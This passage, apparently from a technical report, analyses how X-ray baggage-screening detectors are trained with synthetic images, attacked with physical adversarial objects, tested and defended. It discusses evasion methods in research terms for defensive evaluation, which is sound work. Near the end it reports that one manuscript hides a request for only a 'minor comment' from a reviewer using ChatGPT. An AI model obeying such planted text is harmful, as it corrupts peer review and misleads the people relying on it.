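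A large number of artificial images can also hide how few originals there are. A thousand composites made from five scans of a hammer still contain only five views of it. The varied backgrounds should help the detector find the hammer in crowded bags when it appears in one of those views, but not when it appears in others. A developer should therefore report the number of physical items and original scans alongside the number of images.

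Artificial test images can make a detector look much better than it is. Bhowmik and colleagues' detector trained on composited images had an mAP of 0.91 on composited test images and 0.78 on real ones. For knives, the scores were 0.86 and 0.66, so a developer who tested only on composites would have missed most of the detector's weakness on knives. The composites also seem to have been easier, since the detector trained on real images scored 0.91 on composites and 0.88 on real images.

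Separating the training and test items doesn't solve this. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) projected threats into half of 100,000 cargo images. Its training and test sets shared no threats or backgrounds, but the test threats were still projections. The study cites earlier work that found such projections indistinguishable from real threat images. Even so, a network may pick up on traces that people don't notice.

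Artificial images are unlikely to help with an item that nobody has scanned or modelled. Projection needs an image of the item, and a diffusion model trained without one has no data on how the item looks in X-rays. Simulation is the exception, because it can start from a design instead of a scan. Its results still need checking against a real example, since a mistake in the assumed materials would affect every image.

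### Checking whether the added images help

Before making any artificial images, the developer should set aside some physical items, some bags and, if possible, all the scans from one scanner. Nothing in this set must appear in the composites or in the generative model's training data, and the final test should use only real scans from it. The developer should report results for the unused scanner separately, because Gao and colleagues note that differences between scanners make costly retraining necessary. Artificial images made from one machine's scans may not reduce those differences.

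The developer then trains three detectors for the same number of steps. The first learns from the real images alone, the second from the real and artificial images, and the third from the real images with those of rare items repeated until the items appear as often as in the second set. If the second detector beats the first but not the third, the gain came from seeing rare items more often, and the artificial images were unnecessary. The developer should also try different numbers of artificial images and choose between them using real scans kept separate from the final test set.

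Each detector needs several training runs and a threshold that gives it the same false-alarm rate as the others on real harmless bags, as when testing a correction for imbalance. False alarms need particular attention here because neither Bhowmik and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report how often their detectors raise an alarm on a harmless bag. Every image in Sun and colleagues' PIDray test contains a prohibited item, so that test couldn't have shown an increase in these alarms.

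Running both detectors on the same scans makes small gains easier to confirm. Suppose that in 200 scans of a rare item, the detector trained with artificial images finds 20 that the other misses and misses 8 that the other finds, so its detection rate is 6 percentage points higher. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, again assuming independent scans.

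With only ten hammers, the developer can train on eight and test on the other two, changing the pair over five rounds so that every hammer is tested once. This takes fairly little work with projection, which needs only new composites and a retrained detector each round. A generative model would also need retraining each round, because a model already trained on all ten hammers could reproduce the test items in the training images.

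## Testing the detector against deliberate manipulation

A detector that has learned from plenty of hammers, real or artificial, may still miss one if somebody sets out to mislead it. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this evasion: the attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input. (Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.)

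### Why small changes add up

Any definition of an adversarial perturbation has to limit the size of the change, since anyone can make a detector miss a knife by blacking out the whole picture. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the most common limit. For an image x and a change δ, it requires

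|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is a small number. The worst case is whichever permitted change increases the detector's error the most.

A very simple model shows why even a tiny ε can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. If every pixel changes by a single step, which nobody would notice, and every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by

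10,000 × 0.05 × 1/255 ≈ 2

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.05 × 1/255, or about 0.02, a hundred times less.

Detectors commonly convert such a score into a confidence between 0 and 1 by treating it as the logarithm of the odds. A fall of 2 in the score then lowers a confidence of 80% to about 35%, while a fall of 0.02 leaves it at about 80%. The gap widens in larger images because the worst-case change in score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random change grows only with the square root of that number.

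According to NIST, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks. Neural networks aren't linear, but over very small changes to the input they behave enough like linear models to be vulnerable in the same way. A detector that copes well with random noise may therefore still do badly against a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

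The limit on each pixel doesn't suit physical objects, because an object in a bag affects only the part of the picture it covers but can change that part a great deal. Even for image files, Winter and colleagues found that researchers use ε inconsistently. One published method with ε set to 5 produced changes of up to 7. An assessor comparing two attacks should measure the changes each one made.

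### What the attacker can reach, and what counts as success

A digital attack alters the image file, and a physical attack alters what goes through the scanner. As noted in the assessment plan, a passenger normally has only physical access. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because the effect has to survive the scan and the other items in the bag. NIST describes early examples that used printed eyeglass frames against face recognition and stickers against road-sign recognition. Both relied on visible patterns, which hardly show up in an X-ray, so they provided little evidence about whether a physical attack on a baggage detector would work.

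Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A white-box test is therefore useful even if no outsider is likely to obtain the model.

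Black-box attackers have two main options. The first is to query the model repeatedly, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A passenger can hardly send a thousand bags through a checkpoint, but someone with a copy of the software could run that many images, which is one reason to keep the model secret. The second is to prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target detector.

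According to Winter and colleagues, an attack may make objects vanish from the detector's output, give them the wrong class, create boxes where there is nothing, or cause a mixture of these. Some attacks mainly slow the detector down. In screening, a detector that calls a folding knife a utility knife still raises an alarm, and an operator still looks at the bag. False boxes waste staff time but also draw attention to the bag. The dangerous outcome is a prohibited item that raises no alarm, which an attack designed to cause "any error" may not produce. It happens when the item vanishes from the output or the detector labels it as something permitted.

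### The X-Adv results on image files

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test on baggage images in *X-Adv*, a USENIX Security paper they describe as the first study of physical attacks on X-ray detectors of prohibited items. The attack uses adversarial objects that are not themselves prohibited. The researchers first tested it by simulating these objects in existing scans.

The researchers trained four detectors. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose designs, while DOAM and LIM were designed for X-ray images and introduced with the OPIXray and HiXray datasets, respectively. The table gives each detector's mAP50 on OPIXray, the dataset of knives and scissors. "Untailored" objects are plain ones that the researchers did not adapt to any detector. The fourth column gives the average mAP50 for objects adapted to each of the other three detectors.

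| Detector | No added objects | Untailored objects | Objects tailored to another detector | Objects tailored to this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| DOAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| LIM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The white-box attack lowered DOAM's score from 0.74 to 0.23, and the other three detectors ended up at about the same level. Tailoring the objects caused most of each detector's drop, but untailored objects account for 12% to 29% of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the untailored objects failed as an attack, so poor training can't explain the detectors' weakness. That is fair for the average scores, but untailored objects, which only add clutter, cut SSD's AP on straight knives from 0.38 to 0.18.

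The attack was less effective when transferred between detectors, but it still did far more harm than untailored objects. An attacker without access to the model would therefore have had a good chance of success here. However, all four detectors used the same backbone, VGG-16, so their features may be unusually alike. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks on everyday photographs transferred poorly to newer detectors based on transformers, and none of the four detectors in X-Adv is of that type. A site with a transformer-based detector may be less exposed to attacks developed on other types of detector, but it would need a test on X-ray images to know. The finding also doesn't suggest any protection against an attacker who can develop the attack on a transformer-based detector.

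On HiXray, where most classes are everyday objects, average scores fell from 0.63–0.67 to 0.33–0.39. Scores for laptops barely fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop takes up so much of the image that plenty of other evidence remains for detecting it.

The attack also worked on types of item it wasn't designed for. Objects tailored to a DOAM detector for HiXray's items still lowered the score of a second DOAM detector, which looks for knives, to 0.29. An assessor who tests one type of item therefore can't assume that the result applies only to that type.

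### The physical scans

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues put real adversarial objects into boxes with belongings borrowed from staff and students, and collected 80 images from a commercial scanner. They tailored the objects to one DOAM model, then tested three other models that they had trained on scans from the same type of machine. These are the mAP50 scores:

| Detector | No added objects | Conditions left to chance | Conditions slightly disturbed | Conditions most favourable to the attack |
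|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| LIM | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

At its most damaging, the physical attack was about as strong as in the simulations. When the researchers simulated it on the same 80 layouts, the simulated and physical scores differed by less than 0.03 for every detector. Defenders can therefore use simulations, which are much cheaper than scans, to choose which cases to test physically.

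The scores for conditions left to chance probably come closest to what would happen if someone packed such an object without further care. A drop of 0.15 to 0.20 is serious, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from tailoring. The physical test had no untailored objects for comparison, and in the simulations on OPIXray, untailored objects alone lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.12. The results for any single class are also rough, with only 80 images in four classes.

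The study provides less direct evidence about working checkpoints than its introduction implies. Liu and colleagues write there that they successfully attacked a commercial inspection system, but only the scanner was commercial. The vendor's detection software is a trade secret, so the researchers tested their own models instead. Commercial detectors may share the weakness because vendors use similar kinds of network, but vendors may also have much more varied training data and access to the scanner's underlying measurements.

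The test also did not include human inspectors. The researchers acknowledge that inspectors would still make it difficult to get a prohibited item through, and they advised the airport checkpoint they contacted to pay attention to employing them. An inspector may recognise an item the software missed, or open the bag because the adversarial object looks odd. Inspectors may help less if the manipulation affects how the scanner forms the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) examines this risk by testing ten image-forming algorithms for millimetre-wave scanners.

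By the time of publication, the researchers had told two providers of X-ray inspection services and the airport checkpoint about the results and possible countermeasures. Some of the countermeasures recovered part of the lost accuracy. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still cited X-Adv as their evidence that detectors are vulnerable to physical manipulation. An independent replication on other scanners and newer detectors would be valuable.

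### The XAD test set

Liu and colleagues also published a dataset, XAD, for testing detectors against physical attacks. It has 4,537 ordinary training images and 1,050 test images. The test images show 210 arrangements of belongings, each scanned once without adversarial objects and then at four increasing levels of manipulation. A DOAM detector trained on XAD had these mAP50 scores:

| Level | All classes | Scissors | Folding knives | Straight knives | Utility knives |
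|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no manipulation) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Scanning the same prohibited item in the same surroundings at every level is sensible, because a difference between levels then can't come from one set of bags being harder than another. Using several levels also reveals differences that a single test would miss. Utility knives were the easiest class at levels 0 and 1 but by far the hardest at level 3.

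XAD has two gaps as a test for a checkpoint. All 210 arrangements contain a prohibited item, so the dataset can't be used to set an alarm threshold or measure a false-alarm rate. It also has no scans with untailored objects. A defender could fill both gaps with scans from their own machine. They need those scans anyway, because a detector made for a scanner other than the one used for XAD might do badly on the dataset even at level 0.

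### A higher score with more misses

Most of these results are mAP scores, and for an attack they can point the wrong way. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their attack on DOAM with OPIXray images. One aimed to cause any wrong label, and the other aimed to make the detector treat items as background. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the results were:

| Aim of the attack | mAP50 | Missed items |
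|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.23 | 1,274 |
| Hiding the item | 0.39 | 1,632 |

The attack that hid items caused 358 more misses than the other attack, even though it lowered mAP less. If the test used all 1,781 items in OPIXray's test images, the detector missed about 92% of them under this attack and 72% under the other.

A detector can find more objects under one attack than under another and still have a lower AP, because AP also penalises false boxes. Suppose a test set contains ten knives. Under the hiding attack, the detector returns four boxes, all correct, so precision is 1 at each and AP is 4/10, or 0.40. Under the attack that aims at any wrong label, it finds six knives but ranks five false boxes above them. Precision at the six correct boxes is then 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9, 5/10 and 6/11, which gives an AP of 0.23. Liu and colleagues did see more high-confidence false boxes under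 the second kind of attack.

Counting misses also has a weakness, because the count depends on labels. All five classes in OPIXray are prohibited items, so a knife detected as scissors would count as a miss in an evaluation by class, but the detection would still stop the bag. Winter and colleagues propose two measures to separate missed objects from wrong labels. The first is average precision with all classes merged into one, which shows whether the detector still finds objects. The second is the share of all objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. An attack that only confuses labels lowers the second measure and leaves the first almost unchanged.

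Even with the classes merged, the score is an average over all thresholds, so checkpoint operators also need the detection rate per bag at the threshold they use. Akcay and Breckon's survey already lists true-positive and false-positive rates alongside mAP, so researchers who report only mAP for an attack have chosen to leave those rates out.

### Do rare classes fail worse?

The two weaknesses could have one cause. A detector that has seen few examples of a class may rely on a few features, and an attacker might need to disturb only those. We can roughly check this by comparing the per-class results from Liu and colleagues with the training counts in *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* for OPIXray and in *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* (Tao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) for HiXray. The AP scores below are averages over the four detectors in the white-box simulations.

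| Class | Training examples | AP before | AP after | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPIXray** | | | | |
| Utility knife | 1,635 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 22% |
| Multi-tool knife | 1,612 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Folding knife | 1,589 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 34% |
| Scissors | 1,494 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Straight knife | 809 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 9% |
| **HiXray** | | | | |
| Mobile phone | 43,204 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 70% |
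| Portable charger, flat cells | 9,919 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 15% |
| Laptop | 8,046 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Cosmetics | 7,969 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Portable charger, round cells | 6,216 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Tablet | 3,921 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Water | 2,471 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 71% |
| Non-metallic lighter | 706 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

The OPIXray results seem to give the idea only mixed support. Straight knives had about half as many examples as the other classes and kept the smallest share of their AP, but multi-tool knives, with twice as many examples, kept almost as small a share. Straight knives also lost less AP in absolute terms (0.35, against 0.69 for multi-tool knives) because they started with a lower AP.

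The idea that classes with fewer examples are less robust does not hold on HiXray. Water and tablets had fewer examples than either kind of charger but kept a far larger share of their AP. With lighters excluded, the rank correlation between the number of examples and the share of AP kept is about −0.1, which is effectively no relationship.

The score before the attack is a better guide. Its rank correlation with the share of the score kept after the attack is about 0.86 on HiXray and about 0.7 on OPIXray. These figures are only suggestive, because they are based on seven classes and five, respectively. Size may also explain part of the pattern, since laptops and tablets are large and easy to find. Still, it makes sense that the classes a detector already struggles with would be the easiest to push below the threshold. An auditor can use a list of classes with low detection rates to decide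 where to test manipulation first, whether or not those classes are rare.

Lighters are the only class here that comes close to the long tail, but all four detectors had an AP below 0.001 on them before any attack, which left almost no accuracy for an attack to reduce. Wang and colleagues later reported 0.32 for their own Faster R-CNN, so training contributed to the failure as well as rarity. An attacker doesn't need an adversarial object to hide an item that the detector never finds, so imbalance is the problem to fix first. These experiments can't show whether correcting for imbalance also makes a rare class harder to attack.

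### A test that a defender can run

The test should use the detector that the site will run, with the site's scanner and software version. In X-Adv, scores for attacks borrowed from another detector ranged from 0.27 to 0.55 depending on the pair of detectors, so a published result for another model is a poor estimate of how the site's detector will perform. The vendor has the access needed for a white-box test, but a buyer rarely will. Liu and colleagues suggested that the providers they contacted run such tests on their own detectors. The buyer can ask for the results, or ask for an independent laboratory to repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. The site and its regulator need to authorise any physical test, and the testers should store the test objects and detailed results as securely as other sensitive material.

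Before any manipulation, the tester uses harmless bags to set an alarm threshold that gives the site's permitted false-alarm rate, say 5%. The threshold then stays fixed, because lowering it after seeing the attack results would make the detector appear more robust than it will be in use.

Each bag with a prohibited item goes through screening three times: once as it is, once with an untailored change and once with a deliberate manipulation. The item and its surroundings stay the same each time, and the two changes should match in size so that the comparison is fair. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, uses a similar control for image files. It tests random noise and changes in brightness and contrast, each at four levels of severity, alongside two kinds of attack.

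Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 180 of 200 unmodified bags, on 170 with untailored objects added and on 90 with tailored ones added. Its detection rate falls by 45 percentage points, from 90% to 45%, but extra clutter accounts for 5 of those points. Retraining on more crowded bags might recover those 5, but recovering the other 40 requires a defence against deliberate manipulation.

The tester should record whether the bag raised an alarm and, separately, whether a box covered the prohibited item. A bag can raise an alarm without such a box if the detector mistakes the adversarial object for something prohibited. That mistake protects the checkpoint, but the next software update might correct it. Scanning harmless bags with the same objects shows how often the detector makes this mistake and whether someone could use such objects to flood operators with false alarms.

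Testers should report results by type of item, with the same sample sizes as in any other test of detection rates. Averaging results across several kinds of manipulation is misleading, because an attacker can choose the one that works. An item should count as found only if the detector finds it under every manipulation in the test. Two attacks that each leave a detection rate of 70% may succeed on different bags, in which case the detection rate under this stricter rule could be as low as 40%.

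A good score may also mean that the attack was weak. Testers can check this by comparing white-box attacks with attacks borrowed from another model. An attacker who knows the model can do anything that an attacker without this knowledge can, so if a borrowed attack does more harm, the tester has probably run the white-box attack badly. The simulations by Liu and colleagues pass this check for all four detectors on both datasets. Even then, the measured rate is only an upper limit on how well the detector would do against the best possible attack. The rule that 59 scans without a miss put the miss rate below 5% applies to further attacks of the kind tested, but not to new kinds that an attacker might find.

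The test should also cover simple evasion methods. The real cases of evasion that NIST describes come from face recognition, phishing and malware detection. In one of them, researchers examined 4,600 web pages for which a commercial phishing detector gave uncertain results and identified 100 as adversarial. Their creators had used basic tricks such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research. Smugglers may well rely on simple methods too, so the test should include at least as many scans of ordinary concealment, of the kind in PIDray's hidden set, as of adversarial objects.

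Finally, operators should see the manipulated scans during an exercise, mixed in with ordinary ones and with the detector's boxes shown. If operators catch half of what the detector misses, as in the earlier example, the checkpoint misses about 28% of items when the detector finds 45%, compared with 55% under alarm-only viewing. A site that plans to stop showing operators every image should run this test first.

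## Training and filtering against deliberate manipulation

If a detector does badly in such a test, its developer can retrain it to cope with manipulated scans, or add a filter that picks those scans out and sends the bags to a person. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of retraining and one filter against their own attack. These are the mAP50 scores for the retrained detectors on OPIXray:

| Detector | Training | No attack | Under attack |
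|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | Ordinary | 0.741 | 0.231 |
| DOAM | With random patches | 0.739 | 0.467 |
| SSD | Ordinary | 0.722 | 0.192 |
| RobustDet, based on SSD | Adversarial, against the same kind of attack | 0.735 | 0.535 |

The two defences started from different detectors, so each needs its own baseline. Fortunately the undefended scores are close.

### Random patches

The easiest defence to implement is data augmentation. Liu and colleagues randomly added one to four plain coloured patches to each training image, and trained DOAM on equal numbers of original and patched images. The shapes of these patches don't depend on any detector, so a developer can make them without attack software. Training a detector on many images of knives beside meaningless shapes should make it rely less on what surrounds a knife.

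Training with patches recovered 0.24 of the 0.51 that DOAM's score had lost, or about 46%, with almost no loss on ordinary scans. Plain, untailored objects had lowered the score by only 0.06, so better tolerance of clutter can't explain the whole gain.

However, the paper doesn't say whether the researchers made new adversarial objects for the retrained detector. If they reused the objects tailored to the original DOAM, this was a transfer attack, and the undefended DOAM already averaged 0.46 under transfer attacks, about the same as the retrained version. In the worst case, the patches contributed nothing and the gain came from attacking one model with objects made for another. This is probably too pessimistic, since two versions of DOAM should have more in common than two different designs. A fair test would retrain DOAM again without patches and attack each version with objects made for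 it.

In the physical scans, the same defence raised mAP50 under attack from 0.33 to 0.51, while mAP50 without an attack stayed at about 0.91. The defence therefore recovered 31% of the mAP50 lost to the attack, a smaller share than in the simulations. The score for utility knives rose from 0.03 to 0.37, while the score for scissors fell from 0.66 to 0.63, though these per-class figures are rough.

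OPIXray has no harmless bags, so the experiment can't show how the patches affect false alarms. As with composited items, a developer should put patches into harmless bags too, or the detector may learn to treat a patch as a sign of a knife.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random patches with the most harmful changes that the developer can find. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is:

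minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct labels, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss. The inner part searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed image. Training alternates between the two.

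The inner search requires a lot of computation. Nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it in several small steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten of them, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. "Free" adversarial training, which Li and colleagues use, avoids most of the extra computation by using one gradient calculation to update both the model and the change to the image.

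Liu and colleagues trained RobustDet, an existing method, on objects from their own attack and tested it on different objects. It recovered 0.34 of the 0.53 that an undefended SSD lost, or about 65%. RobustDet is a detector design as well as a training method, so RobustDet trained only on ordinary images would be a closer baseline.

Reused objects are a less likely explanation here. The undefended SSD scored between 0.27 and 0.46 against objects tailored to other detectors, and the trained detector's 0.53 is higher than any of these. The researchers also trained a version against small changes to every pixel. Under their attack, it scored 0.20 on folding knives and 0.05 on multi-tool knives, compared with 0.24 and 0.13 for the undefended SSD. A new model facing objects made for the undefended SSD would normally score higher than the SSD did, so the researchers probably made new objects for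 each detector in this experiment.

In the physical scans, adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.59, compared with 0.51 for random patches. For utility knives, however, it scored only 0.18, compared with 0.37 for random patches. Without an attack, the adversarially trained model also scored lower on utility knives than the undefended DOAM (0.71 compared with 0.83), although both models averaged about 0.91. If a larger test confirmed the difference, random patches might be a reasonable choice for sites where utility knives are a concern.

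### Why the permitted changes matter

It isn't surprising that training against pixel-level changes helped so little. In the simple model from the previous section, changing all 10,000 pixels by 1/255 each moves the score by about 2, while changing only 100 pixels by 0.5 each can move it by 2.5. A model can therefore become much less sensitive to faint, widespread changes and still be vulnerable to strong, local ones.

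Work on ordinary photographs complicates this. Li and colleagues tested defences for detecting people, against a printed patch and two kinds of patterned clothing. These are the AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN:

| Training | Photographs without attack | Patch | Clothing, first kind | Clothing, second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel-level changes (AdvOD) | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
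| Pixel-level changes and patches (PBCAT) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Pixel-level training helped a good deal here, even though all three attacks make strong, visible changes. One possible reason is that AdvOD starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on a large collection of photographs. Li and colleagues ran another pixel-level method without such a backbone, and it scored only 0.01 on the first kind of clothing, though it did nearly as well as AdvOD on the patch. Liu and colleagues appear to have used an ordinary backbone, so their poor result may be due as much to the backbone as to pixel-level training.

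PBCAT combines a strong change to a patch of an object with an imperceptible change to the whole image. It varies the patch's position within the object's bounding box, because a fixed position would reveal the box's location. Within each patch, it alters only the half where changes affect the loss most.

Combining patches with faint changes matters more than the patches themselves. Training with patches alone scored 0.35 against the patch attack, no better than ordinary training, and close to zero against the clothing. Adding the faint changes raised the scores to 0.73 against the patch attack and to 0.25 and 0.20 against the clothing, and choosing the most sensitive areas accounted for the rest of the improvement. PBCAT's training also included no patterned clothing, which is encouraging because a defender can't know which kind of manipulation will come next.

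PBCAT's results are less impressive with other detectors and with more classes of object. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, it scored 0.58 against the patch, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training. With a transformer-based detector, it scored only 0.17 on the first kind of clothing. Averaged over 80 classes of everyday objects, it raised AP50 under a patch attack from 0.18 to 0.38, so a detector of many classes may get much less protection than a detector of people.

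Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD. The backbone may be a bigger obstacle than the training time. Li and colleagues consider an adversarially trained backbone necessary, and they left out the YOLO family because no such backbone was available for it. A developer with a YOLO-based screening detector would have to train that backbone first or change detectors.

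### Flagging manipulated scans

A filter leaves the detector as it is. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 network to tell manipulated scans from clean ones, using an older and weaker attack, and then tested it on scans manipulated by their own method. It had to recognise a kind of manipulation that it hadn't seen:

| Dataset | Detector attacked in the training scans | Area under the curve | Accuracy |
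|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | DOAM | 0.980 | 63% |
| OPIXray | LIM | 0.965 | 57% |
| HiXray | DOAM | 0.980 | 77% |
| HiXray | LIM | 0.989 | 75% |

They conclude that the classifier fails to generalise. The accuracy supports this, but the area under the curve suggests that it does generalise. A value of 0.98 means that if every manipulated scan is paired with every clean one, the classifier gave the manipulated scan the higher score in 98% of the pairs.

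Both figures can be true because accuracy depends on a threshold and the area under the curve doesn't. Suppose half of the test scans are manipulated and nearly all of the clean ones score below 0.1. If most of the manipulated scans score between 0.2 and 0.6, the scores rank them above the clean ones almost perfectly, yet a threshold of 0.5 misses most of them. An accuracy of 63% would then mean flagging about a quarter of the manipulated scans and hardly any clean ones.

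The ranking seems to have transferred to the new attack, but not the threshold. If each group's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 would allow about 93% accuracy with a better threshold, and the range across the four tests would be 90% to 95%. "Fails to generalise" is therefore too strong, and this experiment is not a good reason for a developer to give up on filters.

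Moving the threshold doesn't require any examples of the new attack. The site can run the filter on its own harmless bags and choose the threshold that flags a tolerable share of them. Under the same assumption about the scores, flagging 5% of harmless bags would catch about 90% of manipulated ones, and flagging 1% would catch about 72%. The filter's false alarms add to the detector's, so a site with a total limit of 5% might allow 4% from the detector and 1% from the filter.

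The ranking may not hold at a checkpoint, for two reasons. The manipulated scans were simulated by a program that inserted the objects, so the filter may have detected traces of the insertion. The researchers tested both kinds of retraining on physical scans, but they did not test the filter on them. The filter may also have learned to flag any unfamiliar metal object, and passengers carry many of these. Physical scans with untailored objects would test both possibilities.

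### When the attacker knows about the filter

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a filter, the attacker looks for a manipulation that both misleads the detector and passes the filter. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to bypass ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) compared 11 defences on photographs of people. The study used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Most defences find the patch and paint it out or smooth it before the image reaches the detector. Against attacks that were not adapted to the defence, the best three raised the average AP50 from 0.31 to about 0.76. One of them, PAD, took around 30 seconds per image, whereas the hold-baggage system at Maastricht handles a bag every two seconds.

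Zheng and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks, which could get past many of the defences. SAC, which looks for the outline of a patch, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity, which makes it hard for an attacker to work out which changes would help. That is a weak reason for confidence, because a better attack may overcome the difficulty. Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring. These defences look for properties that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

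Li and colleagues tested five of the same defences with an adaptive patch attack. Both studies used Faster R-CNN, and the scores are AP50 for people:

| Defence | Attacks that ignore the defence (Zheng and colleagues) | Adaptive attack (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| NAPGuard | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| LGS | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Jedi | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SAC | 0.66 | 0.57 |

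The first column averages several attacks and the second uses one, so the size of each drop is only a rough guide. But the two defences that did worst in the ordinary tests did best in the adaptive one, and LGS did worse than no defence. A buyer who relied on a vendor's results from ordinary attacks would have chosen the wrong product. The two studies' results for SAC also conflict, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on how well the testers design the adaptive attack. None of the five defences scored above 0.05 against the patterned clothing.

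Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on their new, more varied dataset, which raised AP50 by an average of 15 percentage points. The average gain was 29 points for two kinds of patch that the training set left out, although one filter's jump from 0.04 to 0.71 accounts for much of that.

### From photographs to X-ray images

Painting out a suspicious area is riskier in an X-ray than in a photograph, because the same pixels may also show part of an overlapping knife. At a checkpoint, it is better for the filter to just raise an alarm, since staff can open the bag.

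Filters that look for busy texture, such as LGS, probably won't transfer to X-ray images, because these have so little texture. Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for a limited number of patches of limited size, and they scored well below the best other defences in the benchmark. Their guarantees also assume that an object changes only the pixels it covers. That is roughly true of flat scans, but in CT, metal causes streaks that would void the guarantee.

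Adversarial training looks more promising because it doesn't depend on what a manipulation looks like, as long as the training covers something similar. PBCAT would need adapting because it can make pixels either brighter or darker, whereas an added object can only reduce how much of the beam gets through. A version for X-rays could restrict the changes to those that attenuation allows. Neither study tested whether it would protect a baggage detector, or whether a backbone adversarially trained on photographs would help.

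Newer X-ray research doesn't necessarily fill this gap, even when researchers claim robustness. Hossain and colleagues include a loss term for resisting perturbations and train with blur, noise and masked areas. However, none of their listed experiments tests an attack; they cover accuracy, comparisons with other methods, transfer to other datasets, the contribution of components, and interpretability. The component test doesn't cover the perturbation term either. The manuscript also contains a request for only a "minor comment" if a reviewer uploads it to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to wait for independent results.

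### Do rare classes gain less?

Adversarial training adds no new examples of a rare class, and it could widen the gap between common and rare classes. In the earlier calculation, a network that couldn't yet distinguish hammers gave every object a hammer score of 0.5%. Suppose that the attacks used in training can divide the odds implied by that score by ten on real hammers and multiply them by ten on everything else. Training raises the score on hammers and lowers it on the 12,217 other items, whose scores the attacks have inflated. These two effects balance only when the score on unmanipulated objects has fallen to about 0.05%. For pliers, the same calculation gives a fall from 32% to 8%, so the odds drop tenfold for hammers and about fivefold for pliers.

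This is close to a worst case, because few attacks would make all other items look like hammers. Attacks that only hide items leave the class balance almost unchanged, which is another reason to train against them.

The per-class results from Liu and colleagues offer a rough check. The table shows how much of the AP lost to the attack each defence recovered on OPIXray. The adversarial training figure for straight knives is derived from the average and the values for the other four classes.

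| Class | Training examples | Random patches (DOAM) | Adversarial training (SSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility knife | 1,635 | 38% | 64% |
| Multi-tool knife | 1,612 | 51% | 64% |
| Folding knife | 1,589 | 51% | 58% |
| Scissors | 1,494 | 53% | 83% |
| Straight knife | 809 | 35% | 52% |

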